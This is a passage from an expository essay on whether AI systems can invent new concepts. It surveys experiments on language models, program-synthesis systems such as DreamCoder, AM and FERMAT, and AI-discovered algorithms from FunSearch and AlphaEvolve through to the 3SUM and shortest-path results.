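which no fraction solves. The substitution $x = t - 2/t$ turns the left side into $t^5 - 32/t^5$. If we write $s$ for $t^5$, the equation becomes $s - 32/s = 4$, and one solution is $s = 8$. This gives $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196.

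Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems for each kind of test. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty and to 83% on harder puzzles. The gains in geometry were smaller. In the compositional tests, training raised the model's score on one individual skill, rotating polygons, from 13% to 69%, but scores on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than 6 percentage points.

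The trained model often scored 0% on transformative problems. Its score on one type rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier versions. On another type, finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered the model's score by 30 points, from about 70%, apparently by strengthening a habit that interfered with solving the problem.

These results are more about choosing a method than inventing one. The substitution above is a version of the one Cardano used for cubic equations, so the text Qwen first learned from very probably contained it, even though the practice problems did not. The model was also small, and its training was short, so the experiment could have missed a sudden late improvement. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters that made almost no progress on programming tasks for a long time and then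 suddenly learned to solve them.

Later models score higher, but their scores do not settle the question. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports overall OMEGA scores of 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think and 38.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, both with 32 billion parameters, but an overall score can rise without any progress on transformative problems. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.4% of a set of problems that combine or transform skills, with up to 64 attempts at each. However, it had trained on other problems from the same set, so it had practised the kinds of change that the original experiment withheld.

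### Worlds with different physics

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) withheld a set of physical laws, which is more than any of the other experiments withheld. It gave models ten or twelve everyday observations from a world with unfamiliar laws. The models had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate those rules precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and review their own work. Each stage ran in a new session that carried over only the text of earlier answers. To pass, a model had to succeed at each of the first three stages, and in two of the worlds its rules also had to be well organised. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world.

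In one world, force equals mass times velocity ($F = mv$) instead of mass times acceleration. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. An object released from a moving hand falls straight down. The models could not use words such as "mass", "velocity" or "friction", even to say that an idea did not apply.

The models passed 6 of 15 attempts, and would have passed 9 if only the physics counted. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its attempts but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, bringing back ordinary mechanics in four of its five attempts.

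The models also passed 6 of 15 attempts with Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it. They had surely read about this theory many times, but mostly as an example of a mistake. Some failures were partly due to vocabulary. In one, Claude described some bodies as "denser", which counted as bringing in a banned concept.

No attempt passed in Decay World, where every directly measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second. A spring's initial swing of 10 cm shrinks to $10 \times 0.99^{100}$, or 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds. The same rate applies to the temperature of a cup, the rotation of a top and the radius of an orbit. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

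Most of the wrong answers for the size of the swing came from treating energy as the quantity that decays. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second. After 100 seconds, the swing would be about 6 cm instead of 3.7 cm. The models detected the decay but described it using energy, a concept from ordinary physics that the observations did not support.

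The score of zero makes the result look worse than it was, because a model had to get four numerical predictions and everything else right in the same attempt. If each prediction independently has a 62% chance of being right, all four will be right only about 15% of the time. The law is also awkward to apply because someone has to decide which quantities it covers. A radius and its square, for example, cannot both lose 1% per second.

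The models reviewed their own work poorly in every world. They reported no mistake in 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a mistake in the physics. With only five attempts per model in each world, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The marking was also uncertain. Two language models did most of it, and a human auditor settled their disagreements. In the first audited round for each world, the auditor agreed with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 disputed cases for $F = mv$, but in only 3 of 17 for Aristotle's physics.

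### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the model lacked | What it received | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic without zero | Examples of 0 as a number | Thousands of other sums | No |
| Hidden states | Two unobserved elements | Exact rules and the form of the answer | Yes, for most models |
| Transformative problems | Practice with the method required | Practice with a different method | Yes |
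| Invented physics | The laws | Ten or twelve observations | Yes |

Written reasoning explains part of the difference between the zero experiment and the puzzles about hidden states. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answered the puzzles directly and broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Qwen3 8B, which is much smaller but reasons before it answers, solved 77% of the original puzzles. Size clearly doesn't explain this gap, but reasoning may not fully explain it either, because the models also differ in their training. When the researchers let four of the reasoning models write up to 18,000 tokens instead of 12,000, their combined score rose from 177 to 353 correct answers out of 432.

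The puzzles also state the requirement that rules out the default answer. A model that considers a single middle state can see that this answer fails, because fen must move something. In Decay World, the model isn't told that energy is the wrong concept and has to discover this by comparing its calculations with the observations. That kind of checking went badly in the reviews. The practice in OMEGA made the task even harder, because it rewarded the habit that the model later had to give up.

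Probably none of the four experiments tested a strong model that lacked the concept. The small models in the zero experiment had never seen zero used as a number in a sum, but they were by far the weakest of the models tested. The models that could reason had almost certainly read about swapping two objects, Cardano's method, Aristotle and exponential decay. To test a strong model that lacked a concept, researchers would have to train it from scratch on filtered text. Zeng and colleagues discarded more than half of their documents to remove little more than digits and symbols, and they spelled out many numbers as words, so the word "zero" probably remained. A filter for a whole concept would also have to catch passages that use it without naming it.

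## Programs that invent and judge their own concepts

Some older and simpler systems start with so few concepts that anyone can read the whole list, which makes it much easier to check that a concept is missing. These systems solve problems by writing programs. When they keep needing an operation that isn't on the list, they define it and add it.

*Program synthesis* means writing a program automatically from a description of what it should do, often just a few examples. Given that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", the system might write a program that takes the first letter of each word and adds a full stop. The same program turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". The simplest method is to try every program, shortest first, but each extra operation multiplies the number of candidates. Developers have therefore usually designed a special language for each kind of task, in which the useful programs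 are short. This makes the search feasible, but the designer has then supplied the most important concepts.

### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that develops such a language for itself. The system starts with a short list of basic operations and typically one or two hundred tasks, then repeats three phases.

In the first phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks. A neural network takes the examples for a task and estimates which operations the solution will use. The system tests programs in order of estimated probability and keeps up to five that work.

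In the second phase, DreamCoder looks for code that the solutions share and adds it to a library as a new named routine. The shared code may be hard to see. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both work through the list element by element, but the code that does this is mixed with the code for doubling or subtracting. If DreamCoder rewrites both programs to separate out the doubling and subtracting, the remaining code is the same in both. It is a routine that applies a given function to every element, which programmers call "map". There are about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite the programs in this example, and DreamCoder stores them so compactly that it can search them in minutes.

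In the third phase, DreamCoder trains the network to use the enlarged library. The real tasks are too few for this, so it also writes random programs with its current routines, runs them to create new problems, and trains the network on the solutions it finds. As the library grows, these invented problems become more varied.

The second phase needs a rule for deciding which routines to keep. If $L$ is the library and $\rho_x$ is a program that solves task $x$, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

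$$-\log P(L) \;+\; \sum_x \min_{\rho_x}\bigl(-\log P(\rho_x \mid L)\bigr),$$

where the minimum covers the different ways of rewriting each solution. The first term is the size of the library, and the second is the total size of the programs written with it. (For tasks where a program can fit the data better or worse, the formula also includes the quality of the fit.)

A simple version of the rule counts symbols. A six-symbol fragment that appears five times takes up 30 symbols. As a named routine it takes up 12: six for the code, one for the name in the definition, and one for each of the five uses. If the fragment appeared only once, naming it would raise the total from six symbols to eight. A two-symbol fragment has to appear four times before naming it saves anything. Under this rule, the system therefore adds a concept only if it has already found enough uses for it.

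A larger library also makes each step of the search harder, because there are more routines to choose from. The larger library is worthwhile if it makes programs much shorter. With 10 operations there are $10^{32}$ possible sequences of 32 calls, while with 30 operations there are only about 24 million possible sequences of five calls.

DreamCoder saved work in this way when it learned to sort lists. It first defined a routine that keeps only the elements that pass a test. It used this routine to define the largest number in a list, and used that to define the $n$th largest. Its sorting program takes the largest number, the second largest, and so on, and has only five calls. The system found this program in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and according to Ellis and colleagues, a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$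 years.

The new routines helped. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. In drawing pictures and planning block towers, it solved nearly all the test problems. Versions that lacked the library or the network, or that stored whole solutions instead of their shared parts, solved at most 60%.

The routines are explicit definitions, the smallest step on the logical scale. Ellis and colleagues say that equivalent programs exist in the starting language. But the routines determine whether the system finds a program at all, just as inductive sets determined whether automated provers could find a short proof of Boolos's conclusion.

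In another experiment, DreamCoder received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Starting with arithmetic and some general operations on lists, it learned 93% of them. It defined vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. It represented vectors as lists of numbers, so these objects can be modelled in the language it started with, just as complex numbers can be modelled as pairs of real numbers. However, the researchers had prepared separate data for each law, so they had already decided which quantities belonged together, which is a large part of discovering a law.

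Bombelli's case illustrates a limit of DreamCoder, which names only pieces of programs that already work. In a language of real numbers, a program that takes the square root of −121 fails, so the operation would never appear in a solution for DreamCoder to name. The system could reach complex numbers only if its solutions happened to multiply pairs of numbers by Hamilton's rule.

### Predicate invention

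Researchers in *inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from examples and known facts, have worked on the same problem since the 1980s. In this field, concepts are *predicates*, which are properties and relations such as "is red" or "is the mother of". *Predicate invention* adds a predicate that neither the examples nor the facts contain.

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) gives the standard example, which is learning what a grandparent is from the relations "mother" and "father". Without a new predicate, this takes four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. A system that can invent predicates needs only three. Two define a new relation, "inv", which holds between a mother and her child and between a father and his child. The third defines a grandparent as an inv of an inv. People would call inv "parent",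 and *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to find readable names for such symbols. The concept therefore comes before its name, whereas children in Carey's account learn the word first.

*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) counts Galileo's concept of acceleration among the invented predicates that changed science. Acceleration is also a small logical step for anyone who already has the concepts of velocity and rate of change.

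A finite set of examples never requires a new predicate, because a system can just list the examples. An infinite set may require one. Stahl's *Predicate Invention in ILP* cites a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that a finite set of axioms can generate any set of formulas a program can list one after another, as long as the axioms may use additional predicates. Without those predicates, a finite set of axioms may not be enough. No general procedure can determine whether a problem needs a new predicate.

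Some of these predicates go slightly beyond explicit definition. For example, two rules define "ancestor": a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. These rules cover any number of generations, but a first-order formula that uses only "parent" can trace descent only up to some fixed length. The new predicate is conservative, since nothing new about who is whose parent follows from the rules, but it isn't eliminable. Powers in arithmetic also have a step-by-step definition, but they are eliminable because numbers can encode whole sequences.

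Early systems invented too many concepts. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) notes that methods based on what formulas have in common, or how they differ, tended to produce many useless predicates. Stahl describes several remedies. CIA asked a person to approve each new predicate. MOBAL invented a concept when no known predicate could separate a rule's exceptions from its normal cases, and kept the concept only if it appeared in enough rules. A third system risked never stopping, because it could keep inventing predicates to define the ones it had already invented.

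Reuse can work well when tasks build on one another. *Inductive logic programming at 30* describes a system that learned 17 ways of transforming strings of text. It solved the easy tasks first, kept the predicates it invented, and often reused them in harder tasks. It did much better this way than when it learned each task separately.

### Language models and unused libraries

Language models seemed well suited to building such libraries, since they already write code and proofs. LEGO-Prover uses a model to suggest lemmas that might help with a theorem, proves them with the help of the proof checker Isabelle, and stores them for later theorems. TroVE does something similar with Python functions for mathematics problems. Both teams reported higher scores, which they attributed to reuse.

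*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked how often the reuse happened. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the logs of its successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE had kept 15 functions, but only two, a perfect-square test and a primality test, had helped to solve a later problem. Together they accounted for three successes in 3,201 questions. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library but allowed the same number of attempts, its accuracy on number problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

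A lemma can also help as a model to imitate rather than copy. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for such imitation by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. The lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved influenced individual proofs, but they were no more likely than other stored lemmas to resemble parts of two different proofs. Each attempt with LEGO-Prover also cost about six times as much as an attempt with a simpler method, or 14 times as much with OpenAI's o3-mini. LEGO-Prover's advantage over the simpler method disappeared when spending was equal.

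These results don't show that language models are unable to build useful libraries. The tests used models from 2023 to 2025, on problems that gave little reason to reuse anything. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions TroVE faced were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. A model that writes a function to test for primes hasn't invented a concept, because its training data contained thousands of such functions. The systems also have different rules for adding to their libraries. DreamCoder adds a routine only after finding it in several solutions, while LEGO-Prover stores lemmas based on a prediction that they will be useful, which was nearly always wrong.

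### AM and Eurisko

For AM, the program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis in the 1970s, the main difficulty was already predicting which concepts would be useful. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, describes how it explored elementary mathematics by defining new objects and operations, collecting data about them and making conjectures, but did not prove anything. It used a large set of hand-written *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try next and judge how interesting the results were.

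AM started with simple ideas about sets and lists and developed concepts of numbers, arithmetic and divisors from them. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It also looked at the other extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these in 1915.

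The step to numbers shows how AM worked. In Lisp, the programming language AM used, a test of whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then compares the rest in the same way until both lists run out. Deleting the comparison of elements leaves a program that tests only whether the lists run out together, and so whether they have the same number of elements.

AM eventually stopped finding anything of interest. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this happened because it could not discover powerful new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Its existing heuristics suited sets and lists better than prime numbers. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that it could also change. Lenat (1983) reports results in eight areas, including number theory and the design of naval fleets and three-dimensional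 computer chips.

Work on Eurisko led Lenat and Brown to a second explanation, that AM had done well because short Lisp programs are close to mathematics, so a small change to one often gives another meaningful concept. In other fields, someone first had to design a representation with this property. The advantage also fades as definitions grow, because a random change to a long program usually breaks it. DreamCoder's named routines help with this problem by keeping the definitions of advanced concepts short.

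Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of AI research that builds impressive systems without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found some of the program's techniques obscure, which makes the work hard for others to build on. In notes answering criticism of AM, Lenat (1982) defended the account of its control structure but admitted that some of the rules were complicated. By one way of counting, there were about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very large. The obscure parts, which wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were "at the heart of why and how AM worked".

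That reply is a substantial concession, because if one large rule contained a strong hint towards numbers, then Lenat, rather than AM, supplied part of the discovery. In the same way, a prompt that mentions the lift supplies part of general relativity.

### Measuring what is interesting

In 2000, Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh's program HR replaced AM's hundreds of heuristics with a few general rules for making concepts and a few numerical measures for ranking them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a system built on the same plan.

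Three of these rules lead from multiplication to prime numbers:

1. Start with the relation $y = x \times z$. The rule "exists" removes $z$ and gives "there is a $z$ such that $y = x \times z$", which means that $x$ divides $y$.
2. The rule "size" counts the values of $x$ for which this holds, which gives the number of divisors of $y$.
3. The rule "specialize" fixes that number at 2, which leaves the primes.

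The rules also generate too many other concepts. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions. If each could apply to every concept in just one way, eight starting concepts would become 80 after one round, 800 after two and 8,000 after three, and only one of those 8,000 would be the concept of prime numbers.

HR's five measures are meant to pick out good concepts. *Comprehensibility* is higher for concepts that took fewer steps to build. *Applicability* is the share of known cases that fit the concept. For example, 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime. *Productivity* is the share of HR's concepts that were built from the concept being measured. The other two measures concern how many inputs a concept has and whether other concepts have the same examples.

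Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a better measure. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write short programs that score concepts, and used each program to guide FERMAT's exploration. The model then wrote variations of the most successful programs, a method taken from FunSearch, which uses language models to evolve programs. In a second version, called EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful parts of the scoring programs and stored them in a library. They measured success by how many items FERMAT rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a number theory textbook. The table gives the average number found in 60 seconds.

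| How FERMAT chose concepts | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from zero, successor and equality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Learned measure, no library | 22.4 | 10.2 |
| Learned measure, with library | 24.0 | 9.6 |

The learned measures were much better than the hand-made ones when the system started from arithmetic. Adding a library made little difference, and the results with it varied widely between runs. The library often sped up early progress, but later the model kept reusing the same parts and stopped producing varied programs.

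The target is the main limitation for the question of new concepts. A measure rewarded for leading to textbook concepts is fitted to what textbook authors have already chosen, so a valuable concept that nobody had thought of would score zero.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) also learned from human choices. Contributors to Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, mark some of the theorems and definitions in each file as the main ones. Gangloff tested how well a simple statistical model could predict these choices. The model ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field 78% of the time, using only features of the theorem's statement, its proof and the earlier results it depends on. Adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the predictions.

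Definitions were much harder to judge. The features available at the start ranked the marked definition higher only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later use ranked it higher 68% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model far behind those of 2026, did so 55% of the time when acting as judge. The form of a definition did not predict how much it would be used. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. Contributors may mark a definition as important partly because they already know how the rest of the file uses it, but this supports the point that judging a definition requires seeing how it is used.

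### What experts think of models' new concepts

In *Beyond Noise*, a study presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge concepts that language models had invented. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-max produced 32,400 new concepts from 450 technical terms in communications, electromagnetics and AI. Eight researchers with relevant backgrounds rated a sample of 360 on scales from 1 to 5, with three raters for each concept.

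Of the 360 concepts, only 17 (4.7%) scored at least 4 for both novelty and plausibility. Another 64 scored at least 4 for novelty but below 4 for plausibility. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.7% as the share of highly novel concepts that were also plausible, but the correct share is 21% (17 of 81). Only six concepts passed when the plausibility threshold was raised to 4.5. The raters belonged to the team that ran the study, so an independent panel might have given lower scores.

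One of the successes, "Neural MIMO Networks", applies the idea behind radio systems that use many antennas to send several streams of data at once to the layers of a neural network. One of the failures proposes error-correcting codes that use quantum entanglement to send information faster than light, which physics rules out. Even the successful example is what Boden calls combinational creativity, since it joins two familiar ideas.

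Yan and colleagues also tested whether an old model could anticipate later research. They took 20 concepts published in 2024 or later, each combining an idea from communications with one from AI, and split each into its two parts. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, then combined every communications idea with every AI idea, for 400 pairs in all. For 17 of the 20 original pairs, GPT-4o judged the model's concept consistent with the published one.

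This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers already knew the answers when they chose the ingredients. GPT-4o also gave the other 383 combinations an average plausibility of 3.23 out of 4. If nearly everything looks plausible, the scores are little help in identifying the 20 combinations researchers would publish. The model could produce the right concepts, but neither model had shown that it could distinguish them from the rest.

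Novelty alone is a poor guide to creativity in other kinds of writing too. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that about 91% of the phrases with the rarest word sequences in a collection of texts were not considered creative by expert writers.

### Why judging costs more than generating

From a list of 50 properties that a whole number can have, such as being even, being a square or being one more than a prime, we can form 50 × 49, or 2,450, definitions of the type "a number that has property A but not property B". A short script can print them all in less than a second, and a computer can also quickly remove those that no number fits and those that duplicate others. Deciding which of them deserve a name takes far longer. A mathematician who spent one day on each of the 2,450 would need almost seven years.

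Lean can't be used to judge definitions, because a definition can't be wrong in the way a proof can. The only sign that a definition is dull is that nothing interesting follows from it, and finding that out requires searching for theorems about it without knowing when to stop.

Existing measures avoid this work by relying on the past. DreamCoder measures how much a routine would have shortened the solutions DreamCoder already has, and measures learned from textbooks or Mathlib reflect choices people have already made. A measure trained on the preferences of Cantor's contemporaries in 1883 would probably have ranked the transfinite ordinals near the bottom.

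Gangloff suggests that a system exploring mathematics should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. Systems that prove theorems quickly make this more practical, since they can test a definition in hours when a person might need months. But every provisional definition adds to the choices the system faces at the next step. FERMAT sometimes discovered prime numbers, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could do little with the primes.

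## Algorithms discovered by AI

Algorithms are a good target for AI because they are easier to judge than definitions. Anyone can run an algorithm, check its answers and count its steps. Since 2022, AI systems have beaten several records that had stood for decades. But a faster algorithm doesn't have to contain a new concept. Whether it does depends largely on who chose the terms in which the system could write its answers, and on what checked them. The best sign of a new concept is that experts extracted an idea from the result that they could reuse elsewhere.

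### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, finds programs by evolutionary search. A person supplies a simple starting program and a scorer. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a changed version. The scorer runs the new program, which joins the pool for the next round if it scores well.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns a larger version of the card game Set. The game has 81 cards, which differ in four attributes with three values each. Three cards form a set if each attribute is the same on all three or different on all three, and players can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. A version with eight attributes would have 6,561 cards, and the largest collection without a set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch evolved a short program that ranks the cards. Adding cards in that order,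 and skipping any that would complete a set, gives a collection of 512.

People had chosen nearly all the concepts here in advance, since they posed the problem, wrote the scorer and decided that the answer should be a ranking. But a short program is easier to learn from than a list of 512 cards. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that one of FunSearch's programs treated certain coordinates alike, and they got a better result by searching only for solutions with that symmetry.

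AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 system, uses the same loop on longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scorer. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the pool, and the selection also preserves variety, for example in program length. Choosing a good scorer can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

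The loop sometimes finds a new design as well as a better score. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to designing circuits for quantum computers, which cannot simply erase intermediate results. In seven of eight tasks, it found circuits that needed fewer qubits and fewer of one resource-intensive operation than the best earlier designs. In the eighth, modular inversion (a kind of division used in number theory), it found a different way to keep the calculation reversible, which made it practical to use an existing algorithm that had seemed unsuitable for quantum computers. Other designers can reuse a technique like this more easily than a slightly smaller circuit.

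### Multiplying matrices

The clearest example of a fixed vocabulary is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The product of two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ is

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & s \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} t & u \\ v & w \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} pt+qv & pu+qw \\ rt+sv & ru+sw \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are four entries with two multiplications each, so the obvious method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

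$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= p(u-w), & M_2 &= (p+q)w,\\
M_3 &= s(v-t), & M_4 &= (r+s)t,\\
M_5 &= (p+s)(t+w), & M_6 &= (q-s)(v+w),\\
M_7 &= (r-p)(t+u).
\end{aligned}$$

The top right entry of $AB$ is $M_1 + M_2$, because the $pw$ terms cancel. Computing it still takes two multiplications, but $M_1$ also contributes to the bottom right entry and $M_2$ to the top left. This sharing saves one multiplication overall.

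Strassen's formulas keep the entries of $A$ to the left of those of $B$, so they still work if each entry is itself a matrix. We can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. The method then needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, treated the search for matrix multiplication formulas as a single-player game. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Among methods that can also be applied to larger matrices by dividing them into blocks, it was the first to improve on Strassen's 49 for such matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications by the obvious method, 282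 million by Strassen's and 255 million by the new one. Mathematicians already had methods that are theoretically faster for extremely large matrices.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving a numerical procedure that searches for lists of products. Anyone can verify such a list by multiplying out the brackets. AlphaEvolve's list was new, but it had the same form as Strassen's algorithm from 56 years earlier, which multiplies combinations of entries of $A$ by combinations of entries of $B$, then adds and subtracts the results.

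AlphaEvolve's method also used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. These were avoidable, unlike the complex numbers that Cardano's formula sometimes needs. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed the method into one that needs only fractions.

### A learning rule with blank spaces

A program that learns to play a video game by reinforcement learning needs a rule for changing its weights after each stretch of play. Researchers have designed these rules by hand, usually around a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the program will collect from a given position. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* called it an open question whether machines could discover alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function.

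DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by some of the same researchers, searched for the whole learning rule. Each game-playing network outputs a choice of move and several predictions. The designers gave some predictions a meaning, such as the value of each possible move, but gave none to two lists of numbers. A second network uses what happened in the game to set targets for all these outputs, and the game-playing network's weights change to bring its outputs closer to them. The search adjusts the second network so that the game-playing networks it trains collect more reward.

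The learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games did better than the rules people had designed for that benchmark. Notes on the paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) give its score as 13.86, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human scores 1. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used in the search. A second rule, discovered with a more varied set of 103 environments, did even better.

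*Disco RL* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the blank predictions acquired "novel semantics". They came to carry information about large rewards ahead and about how undecided the player's future choices would be. As in Carey's account of placeholders, the blanks gained a meaning through use. But the designers had chosen to include the blanks and had kept the value function, so DiscoRL added to the old concepts without showing that it could replace them.

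The discovered rule is also a neural network, so it is hard to reuse as an idea. An earlier project, *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, gave its search much less freedom, limiting it to a mathematical framework that already included a popular human-designed rule. The project then studied what the search had found and used it to write a new algorithm as an explicit formula.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

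AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so it cannot have copied its chess concepts from people. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, these concepts are originary. People set the rules, and the result of each game served as the verifier. The concepts are hard to find because they exist only as patterns in the network's internal values.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Then they tried to teach the patterns to four top chess grandmasters. The players first solved positions alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same patterns.

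All four grandmasters did better on the new positions. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. Some of the gain could have come from practice with AlphaZero's general style of play. Schut and colleagues say only that AlphaZero "may encode knowledge that extends beyond the existing human knowledge". The concepts had no names or definitions, and the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

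### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. Another standard problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ points in a network, and its textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so theorists adopted the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

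*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and later checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. The result matters because it shows that the exponents can be lowered at all, but the gain is far too small to be useful. Even if each step took as long as before, $n$ would need 377 digits before the new method for 3SUM halved the work.

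Strassen's formulas show the main idea on a small scale. Someone who wants only the top right entry of $AB$ needs $M_1$ and $M_2$ and can skip the other five products. With large matrices, the same choice arises at every level as the blocks get smaller. But thousands of scattered entries might together need almost every product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with other formulas and failed. Claude's algorithm succeeded with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, in which many entries share the same products.

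Karingula and Lovett (2026) wrote out this sharing explicitly, with help from AI agents, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In their version, each wanted entry is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. Each shared product is used in $k$ entries, and the proof works for any $k$ of at least 81. With $k = 81$, there are only about seven shared products for every 100 entries of the full product. The private product is used in one entry, but it is half as long as the original calculation, and the same method shortens it again.

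Theorists had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into large collections of questions about the members that sets share, mainly to argue that those questions must be hard. If a row of one matrix records the members of one set and a column of a second matrix records the members of another, the corresponding entry of the product counts the members the two sets share. Once there was a fast way to answer these questions, the same translations gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

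People supplied the problems, the translations and Schönhage's identity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams identify the new idea as following only the branches of the calculation that the wanted entries need. Before this, fast matrix multiplication had seemed useful only when someone wanted most of the entries. Karingula and Lovett call the task *selected-entry matrix multiplication* and ask how far others can improve it. On the logical scale, this concept is only an explicit definition, but it is valuable because a single method for the task speeds up dozens of problems. It is also a clear case of experts extracting a reusable idea from an AI discovery.

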